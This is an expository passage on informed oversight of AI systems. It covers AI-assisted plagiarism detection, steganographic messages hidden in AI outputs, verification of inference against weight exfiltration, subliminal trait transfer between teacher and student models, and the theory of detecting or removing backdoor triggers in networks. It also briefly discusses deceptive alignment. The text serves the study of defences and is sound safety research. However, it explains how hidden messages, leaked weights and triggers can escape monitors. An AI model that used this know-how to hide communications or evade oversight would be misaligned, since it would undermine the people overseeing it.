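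The method also requires a list of supplied papers. A language model can reproduce something it learned in training without opening any document, in which case the log is empty. The equivalent log would be the whole training set, and measuring the effect of removing one of its billions of documents would mean retraining the model.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that nobody can verify that a model discovered something new unless its training data is public and searchable. He asks developers to publish the data, the training code, the model itself and the full transcript of the session that led to the discovery. He writes that no major commercial model has public training data, though IBM's Granite models do. Even with the data, a search could miss an old result that appears in another language or formulation.

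### Paying an accuser to name the source

B can also use a second agent to look for copying and reward it for every source that B confirms. The reward gives this agent an incentive to hand over the certificate that A would hide. B doesn't have to trust the agent, because B can compare the essay with the named source. B can discourage careless accusations by penalising each one that fails.

Success depends on whether the accuser can find the source. In the oracle model, the accuser faces the same 2⁸⁰ possibilities as B unless it can see A's queries. Being an exact copy of A doesn't help, because A chose z at random and the copy would choose a different one. The source is easier to find in a library, since an accuser that has read the same books may recognise an argument without knowing which book A used.

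Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise each of 480 published papers as a new research proposal. They then tested how well GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect the copying under three conditions.

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

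The models are good at recognising a copy when they are given the source, and most of their misses come from failing to find it. OpenScholar, a search system for scientific papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected plagiarism in none of the 36 proposals the researchers tested them on.

Without a search engine, GPT-4o detected about 25 times as many copies as Claude. Gupta and Pruthi think this is probably because GPT-4o wrote the copies. If they are right, a detector built from the same model as the author has an advantage, though GPT-4o still missed two copies in three. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the results don't show how often the models would mistake original work for a copy.

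Even an imperfect accuser makes Saunders's penalties much more practical. If it catches 68.5% of copies, the penalty needs to be only about half the gain from copying, compared with 100,000 times the gain when B checks ten random books. B can estimate the catch rate by planting copies of its own, much as the researchers did. But the rate will probably fall during training, because training rewards A for the copies the accuser misses. Gupta and Pruthi also consider their test easier than real cases, since each proposal had a single source and the copying was deliberate. B would have to keep improving the accuser as A improves, as a comment under Saunders's post recommends.

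Both models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at finding sources. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site had not marked as solved. In a study described in *From Solvers to Research*, an AI system screened 700 of the site's open conjectures, and the human experts who evaluated the results counted five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. An AI accuser can therefore find sources that specialists overlooked, but these successes don't show how many it missed.

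*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that automates the search for earlier work on a larger scale. It extracts a paper's claimed contributions and compares them with related work, tying each judgement to a real paper that it retrieved. Its developers ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and published the reports. A reviewer can check an accusation that a contribution isn't new by opening the cited paper.

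When the accuser finds nothing, B has much less evidence to check. Cryptographic and interactive protocols can confirm that someone searched a database correctly, provided that a program can decide what counts as a match. In a debate, a false claim that no document matches can be hard to refute, because it breaks down into a million smaller claims, only one of which is false, and the honest side may not know which one.

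Christiano's example assumes that A knows when it is copying and could name the book, which may not be true of language models. Mossel writes that they keep no record linking their text to its source documents, and that they often invent references when users ask for them. He asks whether recalling something with its source is computationally much harder than recalling it without, and leaves the question open. If it is much harder, a model may copy an essay without being able to name the source. Informed oversight would then not help, because an overseer who knew everything the model knew would still think the essay was original. B would have to find the source independently, with an index of the training data or an accuser that can search.

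## Pictures with hidden messages: the proof of harm is known only to the sender

B can search a library for the source of a copied essay, but when an AI hides a message in a picture, the only proof may be a key that B has never seen. Hiding a message in something innocent is called steganography. jessicat describes an agent A that produces pictures of cats, which B values only if they carry no hidden message. If B can't tell which pictures carry a message, it has to give the same reward whether or not a picture has one, so A loses nothing by sending messages.

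### Counting the bad strings

In jessicat's simpler version, A should output a random string y, which is bad if it equals O(111x) for some short x. Suppose that x can now be any string of up to 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁹ − 1 such strings, and each produces one bad output at most. Since there are 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, the chance that a random y is bad is at most

2¹²⁹ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁷,

or about 1 in 1.7 × 10³⁸. An honest agent will never produce a bad string by accident in practice.

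To recognise a bad string, however, B has to find its x. Trying every x would take more than 20 trillion years at a billion billion tries a second, and nobody knows a feasible shortcut.

Plagiarism is much easier to search for, and hiring more readers is a realistic way to do it. A thousand people could check an essay against the million-book library in six months, and each new book would add only an hour of reading. With the function O, each extra bit in x doubles B's search and adds almost no work for A, so hiring more people to search is hopeless.

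### What it means for a message to be undetectable

Cryptographers have two standard definitions of a well-hidden message, which Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, attribute to Cachin and to Hopper and colleagues. Cachin's is statistical and compares how often each possible picture occurs with and without messages. If the frequencies are identical, even unlimited computing power can't separate the two kinds. Hopper and colleagues require only that no efficient test can separate them. If a test T answers 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise, their condition is that, for every efficient T,

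| Pr[T(altered picture) = 1] − Pr[T(ordinary picture) = 1] | ≤ ε,

where ε is a negligible number such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

This condition also limits the rewards B can give. Suppose B efficiently computes a score between 0 and 1 for each picture. A test could then flag each picture with a probability equal to its score, so it would flag altered and ordinary pictures at rates equal to their respective average scores. Since no efficient test can flag the two kinds at rates that differ by more than ε, their average scores can't differ by more than ε either.

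If a hidden message is worth more than ε to A, then A does better by sending it. This holds even if B is far more capable than A, as long as B's computation remains feasible. Very large penalties don't help, because B would impose them on ordinary pictures almost as often as on pictures with hidden messages.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result under a cryptographic assumption. For any language model, there could be another that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues construct both the second model and the standard of harm for the proof. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works in every case, but doesn't show that filters fail on the models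 developers train.

### The key as a certificate

A hidden message has a negative certificate if a short key reveals it. If a 128-bit key turns a picture into a page of plain English, that is convincing proof of a hidden message, because there are far too few 128-bit keys for one to do this to an ordinary picture by chance. A key as long as the message proves nothing, because an accuser could make one up to "find" any text in any picture.

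A won't volunteer the key. The recipient may have it too, and B could offer a reward for it, but this works only if B can find a recipient willing to sell it.

Saunders suggests a small experiment on this problem in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. A must remove one sensitive fact from some data, such as each person's age, and change as little else as possible. The overseer sees the true ages for half of a batch and tries to predict the rest from A's version. A's reward rises as these predictions get worse, but A also has an incentive to keep the ages readable by its own network.

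A copy of that network would be a certificate, because the overseer could run it and see how much information A had concealed. Saunders would let A choose how much noise to add to the copy before handing it over, so the amount of noise would show how honest A was. He expects A to find an encoding that it can read and the overseer can't, but the proposal contains no results.

### Looking for the message's effects

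Someone who sends a hidden message usually wants the recipient to do something with it. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare a suspected recipient with a "sentinel", a trusted system of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Suppose each answers 50% of some test questions correctly without the message. With the message, the recipient gets 80% right and the sentinel 60%. The recipient gains 30 points and the sentinel 10, a gap of 20 points, so two-thirds of the message's value to the recipient was hidden from the sentinel.

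This method can work even when the message is perfectly hidden. But B needs access to the recipient, a sentinel of comparable ability, and a task on which the message would help. For example, if a cat picture encodes where an accomplice should be on Tuesday, maths questions won't reveal any gap.

### Supplying the seed and recomputing

B doesn't have to recognise a bad output if it controls how A makes the output. For the strings, B can toss 256 coins, give A the result as a seed, and require A to compute y from the seed with a fixed public program. B then runs the program itself and compares its result with y. The simplest program outputs the seed, so y is bad with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁷.

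An AI that writes text or draws pictures also uses random numbers, so B can supply them and rerun a trusted copy of the AI. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on language models in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They wanted to stop an attacker who controls a server from hiding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in ordinary answers to users. In their design, a log records every question, answer and random seed, and an isolated machine reruns a random sample.

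Checking is difficult mainly because the same seed doesn't always produce the same text. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally this changes a word. The checker has to allow for these differences, so an attacker can hide information in them. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

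Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it, because the machine can process all the words of a finished answer at once. But B also needs a trusted copy of the model, a log that nobody can alter, and a secret way of choosing which answers to check. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that outside users could run similar checks if companies adopt standard software for producing answers. A company could instead supply a cryptographic proof of each computation, so B wouldn't have to rerun it. But Rinberg and colleagues put the time needed for such proofs at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of LLaMA-2.

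Recomputing proves that an output came from A, but not that A is harmless. If training has produced an A that hides messages in its pictures, B's copy will hide the same messages and the comparison will pass. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme catches a tampered server, but not a model that leaks its weights as part of its normal behaviour. In informed oversight, the model itself is what B needs to check. B's seed prevents A from picking convenient random numbers, but A can still encode something it read in its input.

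jessicat's doubt that provably random generation would help elsewhere seems justified, because the strings are a special case. Nearly all of them are good, and B wants nothing from them except randomness. A random sequence of letters is almost certainly original too, but it is a worthless essay. To use the same method for essays or pictures, B would need a trusted program that draws at random from the good ones. If B had such a program, it wouldn't need A.

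### Leaving A fewer choices

B can also limit how much information a hidden message could carry. If A chooses from N possible outputs, its choice can carry at most log₂ N bits. Rinberg and colleagues use a more general form of this rule, in which the limit is the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

Suppose A has to choose each picture from a catalogue of 1,024 that B has approved. Each choice carries at most 10 bits, so A would need 800 billion pictures to send a terabyte. But one picture is enough to send any of 1,024 prearranged signals. A catalogue therefore protects B against the theft of large files much better than against a short instruction to an accomplice. It also limits users to the pictures in the catalogue.

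B could offer more variety by having A write a description, which a trusted generator then turns into a picture using B's seed. If A can use 20 words from a list of 1,000, the description carries at most about 200 bits, while a one-megabyte picture file can hold up to 8 million bits. The user loses any detail that A can't express in 20 words, and B has to trust the generator.

### Re-randomising the output

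Another option is to let A produce any output and change it before anyone uses it. For the strings, B draws a random string r of the same length as y and flips the bits of y where r has a 1. Whatever y was, each bit of the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, so nothing of y's original form survives. But B could then have used r on its own, without A.

B has to preserve what makes pictures useful. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) reviews older methods, such as adding noise and applying filters, which damage the picture and don't work against hiding methods based on neural networks. The paper therefore proposes rebuilding pictures with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures step by step. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*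 (2025) applies this idea to security checkpoints that treat every incoming image as untrusted and alter it within a fixed limit.

This works without B detecting anything, and B never accuses an honest agent. If the changes destroy every hidden message, A gains nothing by hiding one, so B can safely give all the pictures the same reward.

But B has no general proof that they do. Senders try to make messages that survive compression and resizing, and anything B deliberately preserves, such as the number of cats, can still carry information. Ball and colleagues prove a related limit on filters that edit a model's prompts. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, some models will also respond to harmful prompts that survive it.

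### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They may first filter the text for unwanted content, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case in which the remaining text was still harmful. They called this subliminal learning.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and trained a student on the rest, starting from the same model as the teacher. The student never saw the instruction, but it named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers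 with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could have the same effect. Their teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model graded each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

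They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. Its students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often, while a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant increase. An overseer who read these paraphrases for their meaning would therefore have misjudged their effect.

### How closely the models must be related

Early results suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia and OLMo models. They trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

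| Teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

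The effect is much stronger when the models share an origin, but it can occur without one. In one case the preference rose by 61.1 points between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished numbers, pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage.

Other researchers found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals and found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student of the same model through answers to unrelated questions, though the student remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for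 its control.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect also depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompanied the questions. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in its training and 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

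Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers a likely explanation: full training needs orders of magnitude more of the teacher's data than the smallest LoRA additions do. Nief and colleagues' 10,000 examples per dataset may have been too few. On this evidence, full training weakens subliminal learning but doesn't rule it out.

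### The signal is hidden from readers but not from every test

Subliminal learning shows that a filter can detect little by reading content, but the signal isn't cryptographically hidden. Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's sequences and generated new sequences at random from those frequencies. The new sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Someone with a clean dataset for comparison could therefore find part of the signal by counting numbers.

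*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that would explain a dataset. It can identify the teacher's trait even when the data hasn't changed the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) develops a way to discover traits without labelled examples. It also describes an earlier remedy that compares several datasets for the same task, which can stop a student from expressing a trait but not from learning it. An overseer can therefore find a proof of sorts that a dataset carries a hidden trait, without the teacher's help. None of these methods proves that a dataset is clean, because a signal might take a form they don't test for.

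Re-randomising has worked in some of these cases too. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier researchers shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its answers and found that much less of the trait got through in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. The Pythia results suggest that shuffling would help less there, since it leaves the frequencies unchanged. B can't be sure it has removed the signal without knowing what carries it. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

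An overseer can also examine the student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more cat pictures, so the numbers mainly passed on the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it.

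Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student by translating the changes in its weights into words, even when the trait never showed up in the student's pictures. Their method requires the original model for comparison, and it looks for a concept that a word can name.

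## Neural networks with hidden triggers: can a network be certified free of them?

Amjith and colleagues compared a student's weights with those of the model it started from to find the student's hidden trait. An overseer that receives a finished network from somebody else may have nothing to compare it with. Such a network could pass every test and still misbehave on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

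Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax office that buys a network to screen returns for fraud. The network is 90% accurate, and the office approves every return that it doesn't flag. But the supplier has built it so that a tiny secret change to a return, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", stops the network from flagging it. The supplier can then sell the right change to tax evaders.

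If two versions of a return differ only in the spelling of the address but get opposite verdicts, they are a short proof that the network has a fault. The office can check this proof by running the network twice. The proof doesn't show that anyone planted the fault, since networks without planted faults also make odd mistakes. The supplier can produce such pairs, but the office can't. A proof that the network has no trigger would have to cover every possible return, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ returns of just 1,000 bits.

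Goldwasser and colleagues start from a 2022 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such triggers can be undetectable to any efficient inspection of the network. This rules out a general test for backdoors, but an overseer can still check each input as it arrives, since a trigger does nothing until someone submits it. The overseer can also remove any backdoor from the network without finding out whether it had one.

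### Checking each input as it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, analyse the first option as a game. In the game, a network is a function that outputs 0 or 1 for each n-bit input, and F is the class of functions that the attacker may use.

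1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks an input t to be the trigger, using those probabilities.
3. The attacker picks a second function g from F. It must disagree with f on t, but a random input may have at most a probability ε of landing where the two disagree.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or g with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which case it is.

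The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The defender's success depends on the attacker choosing f before he knows t. Suppose every function in F is a lock that opens for exactly one of 2ⁿ equally likely codes. If the attacker knew t first, he could let f open for t and let g open for some other random code. In both cases the defender would see a random code and a lock that opens for an unrelated one, and could only guess. Because the attacker actually has to choose f first, f almost certainly doesn't open for t. So g has to open for t, and the defender only needs to try the code.

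### How flexible the class of functions is

The defender's chances depend on how flexible F is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every combination of 0s and 1s. Suppose F contains only rules that flag a tax return if its deductions exceed some limit. For a single return, some rules flag it and others don't. But for two returns with different deductions, no rule flags only the one with smaller deductions, so the VC dimension is 1.

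For a defender with unlimited computing time and a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender therefore does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by relearning the function from its outputs. The defender runs the function on a batch of random inputs, uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Since g nearly always agrees with f, most batches from g contain no altered answers, so the prediction matches what f would have output. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

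Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With batches of 200,000 inputs, at most about one batch in five contains an altered answer, and the best general prediction method is wrong on at most 0.5% of random inputs. With enough batches, the defender then loses at most about 1.5% of games, by the bound in the proof.

The defence fails when ε reaches about 1/d. By definition, there are d inputs on which F allows every combination of outputs. The attacker can make these the only inputs that occur, all equally likely, and change the output on the trigger alone. The altered function belongs to F just as the original does, so the defender cannot tell that it was altered.

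A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. For a network with billions of weights, the guarantee covers only triggers rarer than one in billions. A trigger containing a secret twenty-digit number would easily be rare enough.

### What a defender can do in reasonable time

That method takes exponential time because of its prediction step. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which classes a defender can protect in polynomial time if ε is small enough.

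In learning theory, a class of functions is efficiently learnable if a program can use random examples of an unknown function in the class to produce a good approximation of it in polynomial time. The program may fail with some small probability, and the user can make both that probability and the approximation's error rate as low as desired with a polynomial increase in running time. Any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning program to make the predictions.

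The reverse isn't true in general. In a model where programs can consult a shared random function, Christiano and colleagues describe a class of 2ⁿ random functions that no efficient program can learn. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a g that is close to f, and the defender wins by default.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and the results lead to a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests that the tree performs on the suspicious input.

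Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. If the trigger reaches its leaf after j questions in the original tree and k questions in the altered one, at least one input in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ gives the same answers to all of those questions. The two trees disagree on every such input, so j + k must be at least 40. In the original tree, at most 1,000 leaves are 20 or more questions deep, and each receives at most one input in 2²⁰. A random input therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions there, so the trigger almost always needs more than 20 in the altered tree. If the defender rejects every input that needs 20 or more questions in the tree it is given, it catches nearly all triggers and wrongly rejects fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000.

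This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function reached its answer instead of comparing answers. They have few other examples. A similar defence for logical formulas would look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but it fails on a formula that Thomas Read found. That formula has a single trigger, yet every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the trigger, so a defence might have to rewrite formulas before checking them.

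### Where the defence fails

The most relevant class for neural networks is all circuits of polynomial size, since these can compute whatever a network of practical size computes. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class is not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist. The second is that an efficient program can scramble other programs so that no efficient test can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. If both assumptions hold, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss.

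A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because the attacker changes the output on only one input in 2ⁿ. The defender has all the information it needs but can't extract it fast enough. With the attacker's secret key, it could detect the trigger easily, so here too the attacker holds the useful certificate.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces networks this hard to read. Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce their particular construction. They leave open whether a defender can efficiently protect the narrower class of shallow circuits, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of n.

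Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of being in training. A rare input without those signs would then act as the trigger. The analogy is imperfect, because nothing requires training to work with a randomly chosen trigger. The voting method is also less convincing here, since it relies on learning to recover the good behaviour, and learning produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could identify the part of the computation that recognises training. The overseer would also have the complete training record, which the tax office doesn't get from its supplier.

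### Removing a trigger without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues randomise the questions put to the network, without trying to detect hidden triggers. The method uses an idea from the 1980s called program self-correction. They liken this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, a comparison borrowed from the cryptographer Or Zamir. An overseer who re-randomises pictures does something similar to the agent's output.

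Suppose a network should multiply any number from 0 to 999,999 by 7 and keep the last six digits of the result. An attacker has corrupted its answers on 1% of inputs, including 123,456. The overseer can get the right answer for 123,456 with high probability, without learning which inputs are corrupted. It picks a random number r from the same range, runs the network on r and on 123,456 + r, and subtracts the first answer from the second, doing the addition and subtraction modulo 1,000,000. Each of the two inputs is, on its own, uniformly random, so it has a 1% chance of being corrupted. Both answers are therefore right at least 98% of the time, and when they are, their difference is the correct answer for 123,456. If the overseer repeats this with nine random values of r and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong less than once in a million times.

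Randomised smoothing, a more familiar defence, runs the network on many inputs close to the suspicious one and combines the outputs. This helps against small accidental flaws, but an attacker can corrupt the network's outputs on all inputs near the trigger without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. The inputs used in Goldwasser and colleagues' method are related, but each one looks like an ordinary input, so the attacker can't corrupt the outputs on enough of them without ruining the network's accuracy.

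The method works only if the correct answer to one question follows from the correct answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of task. If the correct answers are close to a linear function (a weighted sum of the inputs) or a polynomial, they can clean the answers one input at a time. If the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, they can produce an entire clean network. Fourier-heavy functions are a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits.

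They guarantee that the cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original network had a backdoor. They don't guarantee the correct answer on every input. This difference and several other assumptions distinguish their problem from the one in the attacker-defender game.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the trigger? | Chance | The attacker |
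| Who picks the inputs' probabilities and the correct answers? | The attacker | Nature |
| What can the defender see? | The network's full description | Only its answers |
| Does the defender have correct examples from elsewhere? | No | Yes, for some of the methods |
| What must the defender do? | Tell whether the answer to this input has changed | Give an answer that a backdoor can't influence |

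For the tax office, it is more realistic to assume that the attacker picks the trigger, because the supplier decides which returns to help. But the office would also have to know that fraud follows one of these simple patterns, which seems unlikely. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can give their guarantee for every possible distribution of inputs and correct answers, and they call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real networks. Cleaning is also worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new network from scratch, since an overseer with the resources to do that wouldn't need the supplier.

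### The no-coincidence conjecture

Neither defence gives the overseer a certificate, meaning a short reason to believe that a network has no trigger. Researchers at ARC have proposed a conjecture about when such reasons exist, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits as the claim that any circuit with surprising behaviour should have a short argument that explains it.

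The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking program V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

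- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To see why property P is so unlikely, treat a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

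(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and by chance about a million of them should give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ ⁰⁰⁰. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, so not even one of them should have property P by chance.

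Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. This obvious structure explains the property, and π could describe it. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some explanation that V can check.

### Why an explanation is less than a proof

The claim that a network has no trigger can be expressed as property P. Suppose a circuit D outputs 1 if the network misbehaves on an n-bit input x, and 0 otherwise. We can then build a reversible circuit that includes x in its input and flips its last n bits exactly when D(x) = 0. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when the network misbehaves on x. The reversible circuit therefore has property P exactly when the network never misbehaves.

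This construction also shows that checking for property P is at least as hard as any question in coNP. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, π would be a proof and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers don't believe. They therefore require V to reject only 99% of random circuits, which is much easier. One of them explains in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* that few random circuits have an unusual mix of gates, so V can treat any circuit that does as possibly structured without examining it further.

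As a result, V will sometimes accept a circuit that doesn't have the property. Suppose a circuit ignores its first n bits and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Then only 2ⁿ cases matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and it probably can't distinguish them from the ones that don't.

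This is a serious limitation for an overseer. The circuit built from a network and D is far from random, so the conjecture allows V to accept it even if the network has a trigger. If the conjecture is true, every trigger-free network has a short explanation, but a network with a trigger might have one too.

### Arguments and progress

ARC's researchers have some evidence for the conjecture. They report that when they generated small random circuits with property P, they could immediately see the reason for the property by looking at the circuit. They don't know whether this holds for larger circuits. They also considered a simpler version of the conjecture, about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. That version turned out to be true, but for a reason they found uninteresting, so they didn't learn much about circuits from it.

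A sceptic in the same discussion argues that many facts, such as a small program stopping after exactly 100 steps, have no explanation shorter than the computation that confirms them. One reply is that such facts aren't surprising and need no explanation. If 1% of programs stop at that point, about 10 of the 1,024 10-bit programs will do so. Property P, by contrast, is so unlikely that even a search through every circuit shouldn't turn up an example by chance. The sceptic isn't persuaded, and one of ARC's researchers acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

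The conjecture would be difficult to refute. A direct counterexample would need an infinite family of circuits that have property P but no short explanation. Another commenter points out that a proof that the whole family has P could serve as the explanation for each member. Someone could still refute the conjecture indirectly, by showing that every V must miss some circuit, even if the proof doesn't identify which one.

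In March 2025 *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proved that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself in which the 99% can be brought as close as desired to the share of random circuits without property P. V's running time may grow exponentially as the remaining gap shrinks, so the result doesn't imply NP = coNP. The post also notes that refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP, so a refutation should be hard to find. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

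As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample. ARC's researchers suspect that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. According to a preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hadn't worked on it directly for some time before publishing it, although their wider research plan partly depends on it.

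### Estimating how often a network misbehaves

ARC's more recent work aims for an estimate instead of a certificate. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, an overseer who tests random inputs will need about a billion tests to see it once. ARC wants to calculate such rates from the weights, without assuming that the network's behaviour on new inputs resembles its behaviour on old ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple type of network from its weights. The method is more efficient than testing random inputs, but the result is for untrained networks with random weights.

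Such a method would have to account for the structure of a trained network. One of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. He also accepts that inspecting the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, because an adversary could scramble them. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which the tax office can't do with a network it bought.

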